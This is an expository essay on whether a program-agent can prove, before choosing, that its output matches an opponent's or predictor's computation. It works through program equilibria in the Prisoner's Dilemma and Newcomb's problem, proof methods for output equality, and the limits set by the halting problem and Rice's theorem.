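# Can an agent prove that two computations return the same output?

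## Agents as programs, and why a matching output matters

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options when it is unsure what will follow from each. In the textbook case, the agent faces a coin, an exam or the weather. In a smaller family of cases, it faces another reasoner whose conclusion matches its own, although neither influences the other. The other reasoner might be an exact copy of the agent, or a predictor that worked out yesterday what the agent would do today. Philosophers have disagreed about these cases since Robert Nozick published the best known of them in 1969. A question of mathematical logic underlies the disagreement: can the agent prove that the two conclusions match, or does it have to guess?

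The question becomes exact once the agent is a program. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider deterministic agents, whose choices follow entirely from their code and input. They write such an agent's procedure as A(), and its decision is whatever A() returns. A program together with its input is a *computation*. If a computation halts, its output is a mathematical fact, like the value of 6288 + 1048, whether or not anybody has worked it out. An agent that tosses coins is also deterministic in this sense if the results of the tosses count as part of its input.

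### Two problems in which the outputs match

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without communicating. The payoffs below go to the player whose choice labels the row.

| | Other player returns C | Other player returns D |
|---|---|---|
| Agent returns C | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Agent returns D | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The letters stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment, and the numbers are the dollar amounts Hofstadter (1985) uses for the game in *Metamagical Themas*. Defection pays more than cooperation against a cooperator ($5 rather than $3) and against a defector ($1 rather than $0), so it *dominates* cooperation. Two players who both follow that argument get $1 each, when they could have had $3 each by cooperating.

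In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), the players are programs. Each receives the other's source code as input and returns C or D. If the other program is an exact copy, both run the same code on the same input, and because they are deterministic, they return the same output. This rules out the outcomes with payoffs of 5 and 0, leaving only mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, and mutual defection, which gives each 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on agents that form part of the world they are learning about, presents this case but stipulates that the agent receives "conclusive proof" that its opponent is a perfect copy. Outside the thought experiment, the agent would have to find that proof itself.

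Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb, has a predictor in place of the copy. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing if it foresaw that the agent would take both. The agent chooses after the prediction has been made, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the prediction was. Yet if the predictor is reliable, almost everyone who takes both boxes gets only $1,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry, Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis observed in the late 1970s that a Prisoner's Dilemma against a psychological twin is a Newcomb problem for each player, with the twin's act in place of the prediction.

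A predictor may also work from a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a simulation instead of being a copy of the agent, as Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory*. If the agent is deterministic and the model is perfect, the model always produces the agent's action. We write the predictor's computation as B(), with "one box" and "two boxes" as its possible outputs. The text of B() may have nothing in common with the text of A(). The agent has to know that A() = B(), meaning that the two computations return the same value, whatever it is. We call this statement *output equality*.

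### Where causal and evidential decision theory part

According to both evidential and causal decision theory, an agent should maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes. The theories differ over which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theorists use the probability of an outcome conditional on the act, so the act counts as evidence about the rest of the world. Causal decision theorists hold fixed the probabilities of everything the act cannot causally influence.

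A causal theorist playing against a copy starts from some probability *p* that the copy cooperates and uses it for both options. Cooperating is then worth 3*p* and defecting 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1, which is larger for every *p*. An evidential theorist starts from the probability *q* that the two outputs match. Cooperating is then worth 3*q* and defecting 5(1 − *q*) + *q* = 5 − 4*q*, so cooperating is better once *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. If the outputs are certain to match (*q* = 1), cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through Newcomb's problem with a predictor whom the agent trusts at 95%. The evidential expected utility is 950,000 for taking one box and 51,000 for taking both, but the causal theorist still takes both.

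One-boxers and two-boxers have argued for more than fifty years without settling who is right. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave rich. Two-boxers imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and would advise taking both, whatever it contains. It seems odd to refuse that advice when one already knows what it would be. The dispute continues even when the match is certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the causal view even for a predictor who cannot be wrong, because the agent who took one box would still have done better with two. A proof that the outputs are equal therefore gives a strict causal theorist no reason to switch to one box, though it matters to someone who already thinks that the match bears on the choice.

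A 71% chance of a match may be enough for the evidential theorist, but it does not show why the outputs match, which is part of the reason to want a proof. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with the smoking lesion, an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. On the standard evidential calculation, the agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, although abstaining protects nobody. (Ellery Eells worked out a defence on which an evidential agent smokes, but such an agent also takes both boxes from Newcomb's predictor.) Yudkowsky and Soares instead propose functional decision theory, in which the agent asks which output of its own decision function would be best, taking into account everything else that computes or models that function. Such an agent smokes, because the lesion does not depend on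 the function's output, and takes one box, because the prediction does.

To apply that rule, the agent has to distinguish the two kinds of dependence, and it cannot do so from how often outputs matched in the past. The rule also has a drawback, which its proponents concede. The agent must consider what would happen if a fixed function returned something it does not return, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from a logical impossibility.

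### Ways in which two programs can agree

Three small programs, each taking a whole number *n*, are enough to distinguish most of the relations people mean when they say two agents "think alike".

```
F(n): return C if n is even, otherwise D
G(n): return C if n × n is even, otherwise D
H(n): return C if n is a multiple of 4, otherwise D
```

*Identical source code* is the relation between F and another copy of F. It is the easiest to check, because the agent only has to compare two texts, and it guarantees the same output on the same input. It does not guarantee the same output on different inputs. For example, F returns C on 6 and D on 7. Even a formatting change breaks the relation. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with opponents whose code matches its own byte for byte, so it does not cooperate with an opponent that behaves identically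 but is formatted differently.

F and G are *functionally equivalent*. They return the same output for every input, because the square of a whole number is even exactly when the number is even. Their code differs, and G does more computation.

F and H are not functionally equivalent, because on 6 F returns C and H returns D. On 8 both return C, so F(8) = H(8), which is *output equality* in a single case. This relation is weaker than the other two, but it is all that the decision problems require. An agent in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma meets one opponent on one input, so the opponent's behavior on other inputs doesn't affect the payoff.

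A different pair of programs illustrates *mere statistical correlation*. Suppose one program returns C when the noon temperature in Madrid is above 20 degrees, and another returns C when the noon temperature in Rome is. They agree on most days because the two cities have summer at the same time, so an observer could record a long run of matches. But nothing in the two programs makes them agree tomorrow. If it is 24 degrees in Madrid and 17 in Rome, only the first program returns C. Yudkowsky and Soares give a simpler example of two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. If the buyer in Paris had picked a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

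If two calculators are working properly and one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, even if they have different designs and were made independently. This is a *logical correlation*, a dependence between two outputs that follows from what the computations are, without either causing the other. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) shows that an ordinary causal diagram captures this poorly. If a diagram of two calculators doing the same multiplication includes their internal states as a possible source of the agreement, then the outputs are independent in the diagram once those states are known. But someone who knew both states and had not done the multiplication would still learn the second output by looking at the first. To fix this, Altair adds a node for the abstract logical fact and makes it a parent of both outputs.

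Adding the node requires someone to notice that the two machines compute the same thing. This is easy for calculators. For agents, Soares and Fallenstein ask how a decision procedure could recognise its own algorithm in an opponent whose code is written in a foreign programming language or has been deliberately obscured. Proof is one possible answer, since it can show that two programs return the same output even when their code looks nothing alike.

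### Formal systems, soundness and the symbol □

A *formal system* is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The usual example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the whole numbers under addition and multiplication. A *proof* is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule, so a machine can check it without understanding what the statements mean. PA's statements are only about numbers, but numbers can encode the successive states of a running program, so claims about what a program returns, such as "F(8) = H(8)", can be translated into arithmetic.

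A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that an inconsistent system is useless because it proves every statement. For any two programs, it proves both that their outputs are equal and that they are not. *Soundness* is a stronger requirement, which here means that everything the system proves about the programs in question is true.

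An agent can rely on a consistent formal system and still be wrong about a program. Suppose we add the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. If PA is consistent, the enlarged system is too, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. But the enlarged system proves that a program searching PA for a contradiction will eventually halt, when in fact that program runs forever. A sound system proves only true statements, so a proof of A() = B() in such a system guarantees that the two programs return the same output. The machines running them could still produce different outputs because of a hardware error, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit.

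Logicians also need to talk about PA's proofs within PA itself. The notation PA ⊢ φ means that PA proves the sentence φ. Since numbers can encode proofs as well as programs, a sentence of arithmetic can express that some number encodes a PA proof of φ. This sentence is written □φ and called the *provability statement* for φ. Levine explains that □φ can appear as a line in PA's own proofs, while PA ⊢ φ is an assertion that people make about PA. The sentence □ₖφ means that φ has a proof of length at most *k*, which an agent can test by checking the finitely many candidates. A search for a proof of any length may never end, and no general method decides for every pair of programs whether their outputs are equal.

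If ⊥ stands for a contradiction, the sentence ¬□⊥, "there is no proof of a contradiction", expresses the consistency of PA. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of PA's strength cannot prove this sentence about itself (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* entry states the theorem in this notation). So a person who trusts PA can infer φ from "φ has a proof", but PA itself cannot in general make that inference. This restriction is important for an agent whose opponent is also searching for proofs.

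### Superrationality, and the question in its exact form

The idea that similar reasoners reach similar conclusions is older than the formal work on agents as programs. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate. Barasz and colleagues quote Howard's later explanation of the argument, which compares the players to "two good students given the same sum to calculate". Hofstadter gives the example of a schoolgirl and a schoolboy in distant counties who each divide 507 by 13. Before working it out, she thinks the answer might be 49 or 39, but she already knows that he will get the same answer she does.

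Hofstadter calls thinkers *superrational* if they are rational, count on one another to be rational, count on one another to count on it, and so on without end. Superrational players in a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma see that they will all return the same answer, compare the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with the 1 for mutual defection, and cooperate. In 1983 he tried the idea by mail on twenty friends, each of whom made a single choice that was played against each of the other nineteen. Universal cooperation would have paid $57 each and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. Hofstadter had expected a majority to cooperate, though he had not counted on every one of them to see the argument. The argument works only among players who all reason to the same answer. These twenty did not, and none of them could have checked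 whether the others would, because the rules barred them from consulting one another.

An agent that can read two programs' source code can try to prove that their outputs match. Let A() be the agent's own computation and B() the copy's or the predictor's. The agent needs a proof of A() = B() in a sound formal system before it knows what either computation returns. If it has time to examine proofs of length up to *k*, then □ₖ(A() = B()) must be true, meaning that A() = B() has a proof no longer than *k*. Running both programs to the end would also show whether their outputs match, but by then A() has returned and the agent has already chosen. And if B() works by running A(), an agent that tries to run B() first starts an endless loop in which each program runs the other.

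The proof must therefore show that the outputs are both C or both D without showing which. Sometimes that is easy. Let *n* be the number of primes below 10¹⁰⁰. Nobody knows whether *n* is even, so nobody knows what F(*n*) or G(*n*) returns, but F(*n*) = G(*n*) follows in one line from the fact about even squares. It is much less obvious that an agent can do the same when one of the two computations is the one searching for the proof.

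## Ways to prove that two outputs are equal

### Comparing the source code

The simplest way to prove that two outputs are equal is to compare the two programs and their inputs character by character. If the agent finds no difference, then A() = B(), as with the exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent does not have to understand the code or know how long it takes to run.

CliqueBot bases its choice on this comparison. McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Tennenholtz in 2004 each published a version of it.

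```
CliqueBot(opponent's source code):
    if it is identical to this program's own source code, return C
    otherwise return D
```

(A program can refer to its own text by a technique called quining.) With the payoffs above, a CliqueBot that meets another CliqueBot gets 3. A program with any other text gets at most 1, because CliqueBot defects against it. So a player who expects to face CliqueBot does best to submit CliqueBot too, and cooperation is stable.

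A difference between the text of two programs is no evidence that their outputs differ. Renaming a variable or changing the formatting is enough to make the comparison fail. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Caspar Oesterheld, who studies games between programs, says that one programmer might write "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" while the other writes the same test the other way round. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a C++ version and a Python version of the same program also defect against each other. In each of these games both programs return D, so their outputs match, but comparing their text does not show it.

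A programmer can reduce the problem by making the program ignore spacing and rename all variables in a standard order before it compares source code. The programmer can also give the program a list of acceptable opponents, but Barasz and colleagues object that somebody then has to do all the relevant reasoning beforehand, outside the program.

### Running both programs

An agent can also run the other program and see what it returns. This requires the code, the input and enough time, but again no understanding. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that a completed run is itself a proof of what the program does. Running the program also works when it is too opaque for any other kind of proof, as with a large neural network.

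If both players simulate each other, they fall into the endless loop described earlier. More computing power doesn't help. Suppose A halts after *n* steps. Its exact copy also takes *n* steps, so A needs at least *n* steps to simulate the copy and at least one more to act on the result. A would then take more than *n* steps, which is a contradiction. The post *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012) concludes that an agent whose only method is simulation cannot even prove that its own output equals itself, although comparing source code would prove this immediately.

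One-sided simulation is safe. If one player submits the simulating program first, the other player's best reply is a program that cooperates.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a repair for two simulators that Oesterheld published in 2019. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. If ε is 0.1, each run has a one-in-ten chance of being the last, so a chain contains ten runs on average and exceeds fifty about 0.5% of the time. The last run returns C, and so does every run that was waiting for it. The repair fails with three players because each program then has two others to simulate. At ε = 0.1, each run starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow.

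Even when the repaired program halts, it achieves cooperation without proving that A() = B(). The simulation shows only that the opponent cooperated in a simulated run, which had its own random draws.

### Transforming one program into the other

An agent too weak to evaluate f() or g() can still prove that f() + g() = g() + f(), provided that both programs halt and return numbers. It needs only the law that the order of addition does not matter. The proof is a chain of rewritings, each justified by an identity that holds for all values.

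In the comments on *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, the post's author asked whether evaluation and source-code comparison might be enough to prove every such match. Another commenter offered f() + g() as a counterexample, since the agent would need a theorem prover that already has the law of addition. The reply was a proof of the law itself from the code for addition. Let P(*m*, *n*) compute *m* + *n* by these two rules:

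- P(*m*, 0) = *m*
- P(*m*, *n* + 1) = P(*m*, *n*) + 1

We can define two more programs, A(*m*, *n*) = P(*m* + 1, *n*) and B(*m*, *n*) = P(*m*, *n* + 1). From the rules for P, it follows that both return *m* + 1 when *n* is 0, and both add 1 whenever *n* goes up by 1. Since A and B follow the same rules, they return the same output for every input. We can then prove that P(*m*, *n*) = P(*n*, *m*) with a second argument of the same kind. The author conceded that to use this method, the agent must be free to invent and compare new pieces of code, such as A and B, which appear nowhere in the original problem.

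The argument is an *induction*: the programs agree at the start, and if they agree at one step they agree at the next. Software engineers use the same idea to check that a new version of a program behaves like the old one. Sayedoff and Strichman (2022), in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)*, explain the standard rule for programs that call themselves. Take these two:

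```
f1(n): if n = 0 return 0, otherwise return n + f1(n − 1)
f2(n): if n = 0 return 0, otherwise return f2(n − 1) + n
```

The engineer replaces both inner calls with the same symbol U(*n* − 1), assuming only that U gives equal outputs for equal inputs. The engineer then has to show that *n* + U(*n* − 1) = U(*n* − 1) + *n*, which again holds because addition is commutative. This proves that f1 and f2 agree on every input on which both halt, and the proof never uses a specific value of U. *Operational Annotations* (2021) uses a similar rule, in which the prover first rearranges the code until the inner calls match.

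Sometimes the two programs' calls don't match. In one of Sayedoff and Strichman's examples, two programs compute the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One program calls itself on *n* − 1 and *n* − 2, and the other on *n* − 2 and *n* − 3, so the blanks have different inputs and the proof fails. It succeeds once the engineer expands the call on *n* − 1 into calls on *n* − 2 and *n* − 3. But no expansion helps if one program adds up a list of numbers from the front and the other from the back, because the calls never match, even though the sums are equal if the programs do exact arithmetic.

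### Meeting a specification with only one answer

The agent can also easily prove that the forward and backward sums are equal because each program returns the total of the list, and a list has only one total. For this kind of proof, the agent needs to know that each program meets a specification and that only one output can meet it. The same reasoning applies to Howard's two good students, because each gets the sum right, by whatever method, and the sum has only one answer.

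A fuller example is two programs that sort the list [9, 3, 6, 9]. *Insertion sort* takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into a sorted list, which grows from [9] to [3, 9] to [3, 6, 9] to [3, 6, 9, 9]. *Mergesort* splits the list into [9, 3] and [6, 9], sorts the halves into [3, 9] and [6, 9], and merges them into [3, 6, 9, 9]. The programs return the same list, though their code and intermediate states differ.

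*Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) gives a specification for sorting in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The output must be in ascending order and contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. If lists *s* and *t* both meet this specification for the same input, each begins with the smallest item, so their first items are equal. Removing that item from both leaves two lists that are still in order and still contain the same items as each other, so their first items are equal too. Repeating this step to the end shows that *s* = *t*. The proof requires no sorting and works for lists of any length, even if no one has looked at the items.

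The work is in proving that each program meets the specification. Each proof involves only one of the programs. A thousand sorting programs need a thousand such proofs, whereas comparing every pair would take almost half a million proofs.

The method fails if the specification allows more than one output. If two programs sort a list of people by age, for example, two forty-year-olds may come out in either order. Programmers rule this out by requiring a *stable* sort, which leaves tied items in their original order. Cohen and Sakaguchi (2024), in *A bargain for mergesorts*, used the proof assistant Coq to prove that various mergesorts are correct and stable. A list has only one sorted arrangement that keeps ties in their original order, so these programs all return the same list, even though they merge different pieces along the way. On ten items, one finishes by merging two lists of five,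 and another by merging a list of eight with a list of two. "Return an option with the highest expected utility" also allows only one output, once it includes a rule for ties.

### Why the agent should not learn the value first

Comparing source code, following a chain of identities or using a shared specification can each prove that two outputs are equal without revealing what they are. Running the programs would reveal the output, so these methods have an advantage for an agent that hasn't chosen yet.

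An agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma that learns only which value its opponent returns will defect whether that value is C or D, because defection dominates. Suppose instead that the agent has proved only that A() = B(), where A() is its own output and B() is its opponent's. It can then replace B() with A() when calculating its payoff, and it follows that the payoff is 3 if A() returns C and 1 if A() returns D. The agent can compare these payoffs because it has not yet determined which value A() returns.

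An agent that knew its output equals another computation's, and also knew the value of that other output, could deduce its own choice before making it. Suppose it has proved that A() = C. It then knows that "A() = D" is false, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a false supposition, including a payoff of a million dollars. The agent therefore learns nothing by comparing the payoffs it can derive from C and D.

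*Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the payoff program calls agent() to get the choice and agent2() to get the prediction. The two return the same output but need not resemble each other in any other way. An agent that searched the payoff program for copies of its own code would find the choice and miss the prediction. If it can prove that agent() = agent2(), it can derive that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking two yields $1,000. Nesov adds that the agent usually cannot infer in advance a statement such as "agent() returns one box", although its decision makes that statement true or false.

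### A near-copy, a coincidence and an unconditional cooperator

*Logical Correlation*, a post about measuring how similarly two programs work, describes a twin who differs from the agent only in having a slightly longer right index fingernail. In code, the nail's length could be a stored number that the program never uses. Comparing the two programs character by character fails because of this difference, and simulating the twin leads to the same regress as simulating an exact copy. Transformation works because deleting the unused line makes the two texts identical.

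If the programs read each other's source code, the agent's input contains the long nail and the twin's input contains the short one. The agent then also has to prove that its own output does not depend on this detail of its opponent. That should be easy for most programs, but CliqueBot's output does depend on it. Filan notes that the two wordings of CliqueBot behave differently, because each cooperates only with programs whose text matches its own. Even renaming a variable, which is harmless in an ordinary program, changes which opponents CliqueBot cooperates with.

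The post also describes an opponent that gives the same answer as the agent for unrelated reasons. Suppose the opponent returns C if the number of primes below 100 is odd. There are 25, so it returns C. If the agent also returns C, the outputs are equal, and running both programs proves it. But the agent cannot complete that proof before it has chosen, and no identity or specification connects its choice to the primes. This seems to be the right result, because the opponent would still have returned C if the agent had defected.

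Insertion sort and mergesort go through different steps but always return the same output for the same input. So a difference in steps does not show that two programs match by accident. The post leans toward the view that it does, and proposes a graded score that compares the programs' intermediate states. The agent needs a proof of equality that does not depend on first finding out what each program returns.

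An opponent that always cooperates is an extreme case of the coincidence. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls this opponent CooperateBot, and its code is the single instruction to return C. An agent can simulate CooperateBot because CooperateBot doesn't simulate anyone. But B() always returns C, so A() = B() is true only if the agent cooperates, and proving it amounts to proving that the agent will cooperate. An agent that finds no such proof but sees that the opponent returns C can defect and get 5.

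A test weaker than output equality leads to a different choice. Critch and colleagues define a program called CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Oesterheld observes that a statement of this kind is easy to prove about a near-copy, without knowing whether either half is true, because both halves say practically the same thing. Against CooperateBot, the statement holds only because its second half is always true, so CIMCIC cooperates and gets 3 when it could have gotten 5 by defecting. Output equality also implies "if I defect, my opponent defects", which CIMCIC doesn't test and which is false of CooperateBot.

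### Following a shared computation

In a comment on *Logical Correlation*, Nesov objects to the idea that one program controls another through their similarity, and suggests that two agents coordinate by both following a third computation, which Nesov calls a *contract*. The agents can learn enough to define a contract by reading each other's code, and they can agree to follow it before either has worked out its result.

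Let K() be a program that compares the payoff if both players return C with the payoff if both return D, and returns the better choice. Suppose A and B both end with the instruction "return K()". Then A() = K() and B() = K(), so A() = B(). The proof uses only this fact about each agent, so the rest of their code may be in different languages and of very different lengths. It also doesn't require running K(). In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, K() returns C because the payoff is 3 if both return C and 1 if both return D, but the outputs would match even if a badly designed K() returned D.

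The agents have to commit to returning K()'s output before they see it. If A runs K(), sees C, and then reconsiders because defecting against a cooperator has a payoff of 5, A is no longer a program that returns K(), and the proof fails. The proof also fails under a looser arrangement that Nesov mentions, in which many contracts each influence the agents' decisions slightly, as social norms do. These contracts may make the agents' choices more alike, but A() need not equal the output of any one of them.

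A contract makes the proof shorter, but each agent still has to prove that the other follows it. To show that B follows it, the other agent needs a proof that B() = K(), which is itself a claim that two outputs are equal. Finding K's text in B's code doesn't prove this, because B might run K() and discard the result. The proof is short if B's designer made the last line a plain "return K()", but it may be very hard to find if B is a large program that wasn't written to be easy to read.

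## What no general method can decide

For some versions of the question, no single method can take any two programs and always answer correctly, no matter how fast the computer is. Each way of proving that two outputs are equal works for some pairs of programs and fails for others, so the agent has to choose a method.

A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if some program halts with the right answer in every case, and *undecidable* if no program does. The table lists four versions of the agent's question. A computation that runs forever returns no output, so it can't return the same output as any computation.

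| What the agent compares | Can one method decide every case? | Does every true equality have a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Two computations that both halt | Yes, by running them | Yes |
| Two computations that may run forever | No | Yes |
| Two programs that halt on every input, compared on all inputs | No | Not in any single sound formal system |
| Two circuits with the same fixed number of input bits, compared on all inputs | Yes, by trying every input | Yes, but perhaps only a very long one |

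### The halting problem

The undecidable versions all go back to the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program halts on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that it is undecidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* entry gives a short proof by contradiction. Suppose that HALTS(*p*, *x*) always returned the right answer for program *p* on input *x*. A programmer could then write:

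```
X(p): if HALTS(p, p) = yes, loop forever
      otherwise return 0
```

If X halts when run on its own source code, HALTS returns "yes", so X loops forever. If X doesn't halt, HALTS returns "no", so X returns 0 and halts. Both cases are contradictions, so HALTS cannot exist.

The same result rules out a general test for output equality. Let M be any computation, and compare these two:

```
R(): run M, discard its result, return 0
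S(): return 0
```

If M halts, R() and S() both return 0. If M runs forever, R() never returns. So R() = S() exactly when M halts, and a method that decided equality for every pair of computations would also decide halting for every M. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a *reduction*.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, R corresponds to an opponent that runs M and then cooperates. The agent can see from the code that this opponent will never defect, but it may be unable to tell whether the opponent will ever return a choice.

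If R() = S(), the agent can confirm it by running both programs until they stop. But if M runs forever, the agent may wait forever without learning that the outputs don't match. A program could list every pair of computations with equal outputs by running all possible pairs a little at a time and writing down each pair that finishes with the same value. However, it could not in general tell whether a missing pair would appear later.

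### Programs that halt on every input

An agent that never returns a choice is not much of an agent, so it seems reasonable to consider only programs that always halt. But *functional equivalence*, which requires the same output on every input, is undecidable even for these programs. Let M again be any computation, and define:

```
P(n): simulate M for n steps
      return 1 if M has halted by then, otherwise return 0
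Z(n): return 0
```

P always halts because it stops the simulation after *n* steps. If M halts after 5,000 steps, then P(*n*) is 0 for every *n* below 5,000 and 1 for every other *n*. If M never halts, P returns 0 on every input, just as Z does. So P and Z are functionally equivalent exactly when M runs forever, and a method that could always decide equivalence would solve the halting problem. Testing the first million inputs is not enough, because M might halt at step 1,000,001.

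In this case the agent can always confirm a difference by finding an input on which P returns 1. It cannot always confirm equivalence, even by using proofs instead of tests. Suppose that a sound formal system had *computable* axioms, meaning that a program can tell whether any given statement is an axiom, and that it proved "P(*n*) = Z(*n*) for every *n*" for every M that runs forever. We could then decide whether any M halts by alternating between running M for one more step and checking one more candidate proof. If M halts, the run eventually shows it, and because the system is sound, we can't find a proof of the false equivalence first. If M runs forever, we eventually find the proof. This procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So every sound formal system with computable axioms fails to prove some true functional equivalences.

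If we add a missing equivalence as a new axiom, the enlarged system is still sound and its axioms are still computable, so the same argument applies to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the difference between what a program can list and what it can decide as the abstract core of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

For example, let M be the program that searches PA for a contradiction. If PA is consistent, M never halts, and P is equivalent to Z. But PA cannot prove this equivalence, because "P(*n*) = 0 for every *n*" amounts to saying that PA is consistent. The usual axioms of set theory can prove it, but if they are consistent, they cannot prove the corresponding equivalence for a program that searches set theory for a contradiction.

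PA does prove every individual case, such as P(0) = 0, because each takes only a finite calculation. An agent that encounters P with the input 1,000 only needs to know that P(1,000) = Z(1,000). The general statement, which PA cannot prove, also covers infinitely many inputs that the agent will never encounter.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties that depend only on which inputs a program halts on and what outputs it returns. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can decide for every program whether it has the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of always returning an output and correctly computing addition. Cooperating with every opponent is another such property.

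Being functionally equivalent to a particular agent A is also such a property, since A has it and some other programs lack it. So an agent has no general method even for the narrower task of recognising programs equivalent to itself. This is true even if A is as simple as CooperateBot.

The proof generalises the comparison of R and S. It starts with any program *a* that has the property, and assumes that a program that never halts on any input lacks it. (If the program that never halts has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) For any computation M, we define T(*y*) as "run M, then return *a*(*y*)". If M halts, T does what *a* does, so it has the property. If M runs forever, T never returns, so it lacks the property. A method that decided the property would therefore decide whether M halts.

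Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than a hundred lines, so CliqueBot can always finish comparing its opponent's source code with its own. But a list of acceptable texts can never include every program equivalent to an agent. According to the encyclopedia, every computable function has infinitely many programs, because a programmer can add any number and then subtract it again.

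By Rice's theorem, the agent also cannot check in general that an opponent always halts. In their work on program games, Duclaux and colleagues assume that every program halts against every other. A programmer can guarantee halting by setting a time limit or by using a language that fixes the number of times each loop repeats before the loop starts. Neither precaution makes functional equivalence decidable on unlimited inputs. P needs only a loop of *n* steps, so a programmer can write it in the restricted language.

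### Why two halting computations always allow a proof

Despite these results, an agent with enough time can compare two computations that both halt by running them and checking whether the outputs match. If they match, there is also a formal proof that they do.

U() and V() are two small computations without parameters. U() adds 3, 2 and 1 in turn. Its state consists of the next number to add and the total so far, so it passes through (3, 0), (2, 3), (1, 5) and (0, 6), and then returns 6. V() computes 3 × 4 ÷ 2 and also returns 6. To prove that U() = 6, we write down the four states and check that each follows from the one before, using sums like 3 + 2 = 5. To prove that V() = 6, we check that 3 × 4 = 12 and 2 × 6 = 12. It follows that U() = V().

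The method works for any computation that halts, because a machine can check a complete record of the run one step at a time. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a program can decide whether a relation holds between given numbers, then arithmetic proves that the relation holds whenever it does, and disproves it whenever it does not. "This number encodes a complete run of U() that ends in 6" expresses such a relation. PA is more than strong enough for these proofs, because Robinson arithmetic, a much weaker system with seven axioms and no induction, is sufficient.

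So if A() halts and returns C, PA proves that A() = C. If B() also returns C, PA proves that A() = B(), and if B() returns D, PA proves that the two outputs differ. Gödel's theorem leaves no gap here. But the existence of a proof doesn't mean that the agent can find it before it has to choose. (An agent whose search for a proof affects its own output faces further limits.)

### How long the proof can be

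A proof that records every step of a run is at least as long as the run and reveals the output, so it gives the agent nothing that running the program would not. But the proof that F(*n*) = G(*n*), where *n* is the number of primes below 10¹⁰⁰, takes one line. A proof that first counted the primes one at a time to find *n* would have more than 10⁹⁷ lines.

The agent cannot count on such a shortcut. P(*t*) and Z(*t*) are equal exactly when M runs for more than *t* steps. Suppose a method could always decide this in fewer than *t*/2 steps when *t* is large. We could then write a program that applies the method to its own source code, loops forever if the method answers that the program halts within *t* steps, and halts at once otherwise. Since the method takes less than half the allotted time, the program can still halt within *t* steps in the second case, so the method's answer is wrong in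 both cases. So no general method is always much faster than running M for *t* steps, even though both P(*t*) and Z(*t*) are certain to halt.

Searching for a proof can also take much longer than checking one. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100. A good theorem prover rules out nearly all of them without checking each one, but only if the problem has some structure it can use.

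Fixing the size of the input makes functional equivalence decidable, and it can still be expensive. A *circuit* combines a fixed number of true-or-false inputs by means of AND, OR and NOT gates. Any program with a time limit and an input of fixed length can be rewritten as a circuit. Here is a small one:

(*x* OR *y*) AND (NOT *x* OR *y*) AND (NOT *y*)

It returns "false" for all four combinations of *x* and *y*. If "true" stands for cooperation and "false" for defection, it is equivalent to a program that always defects. This is easy to check with two inputs, but 300 inputs have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

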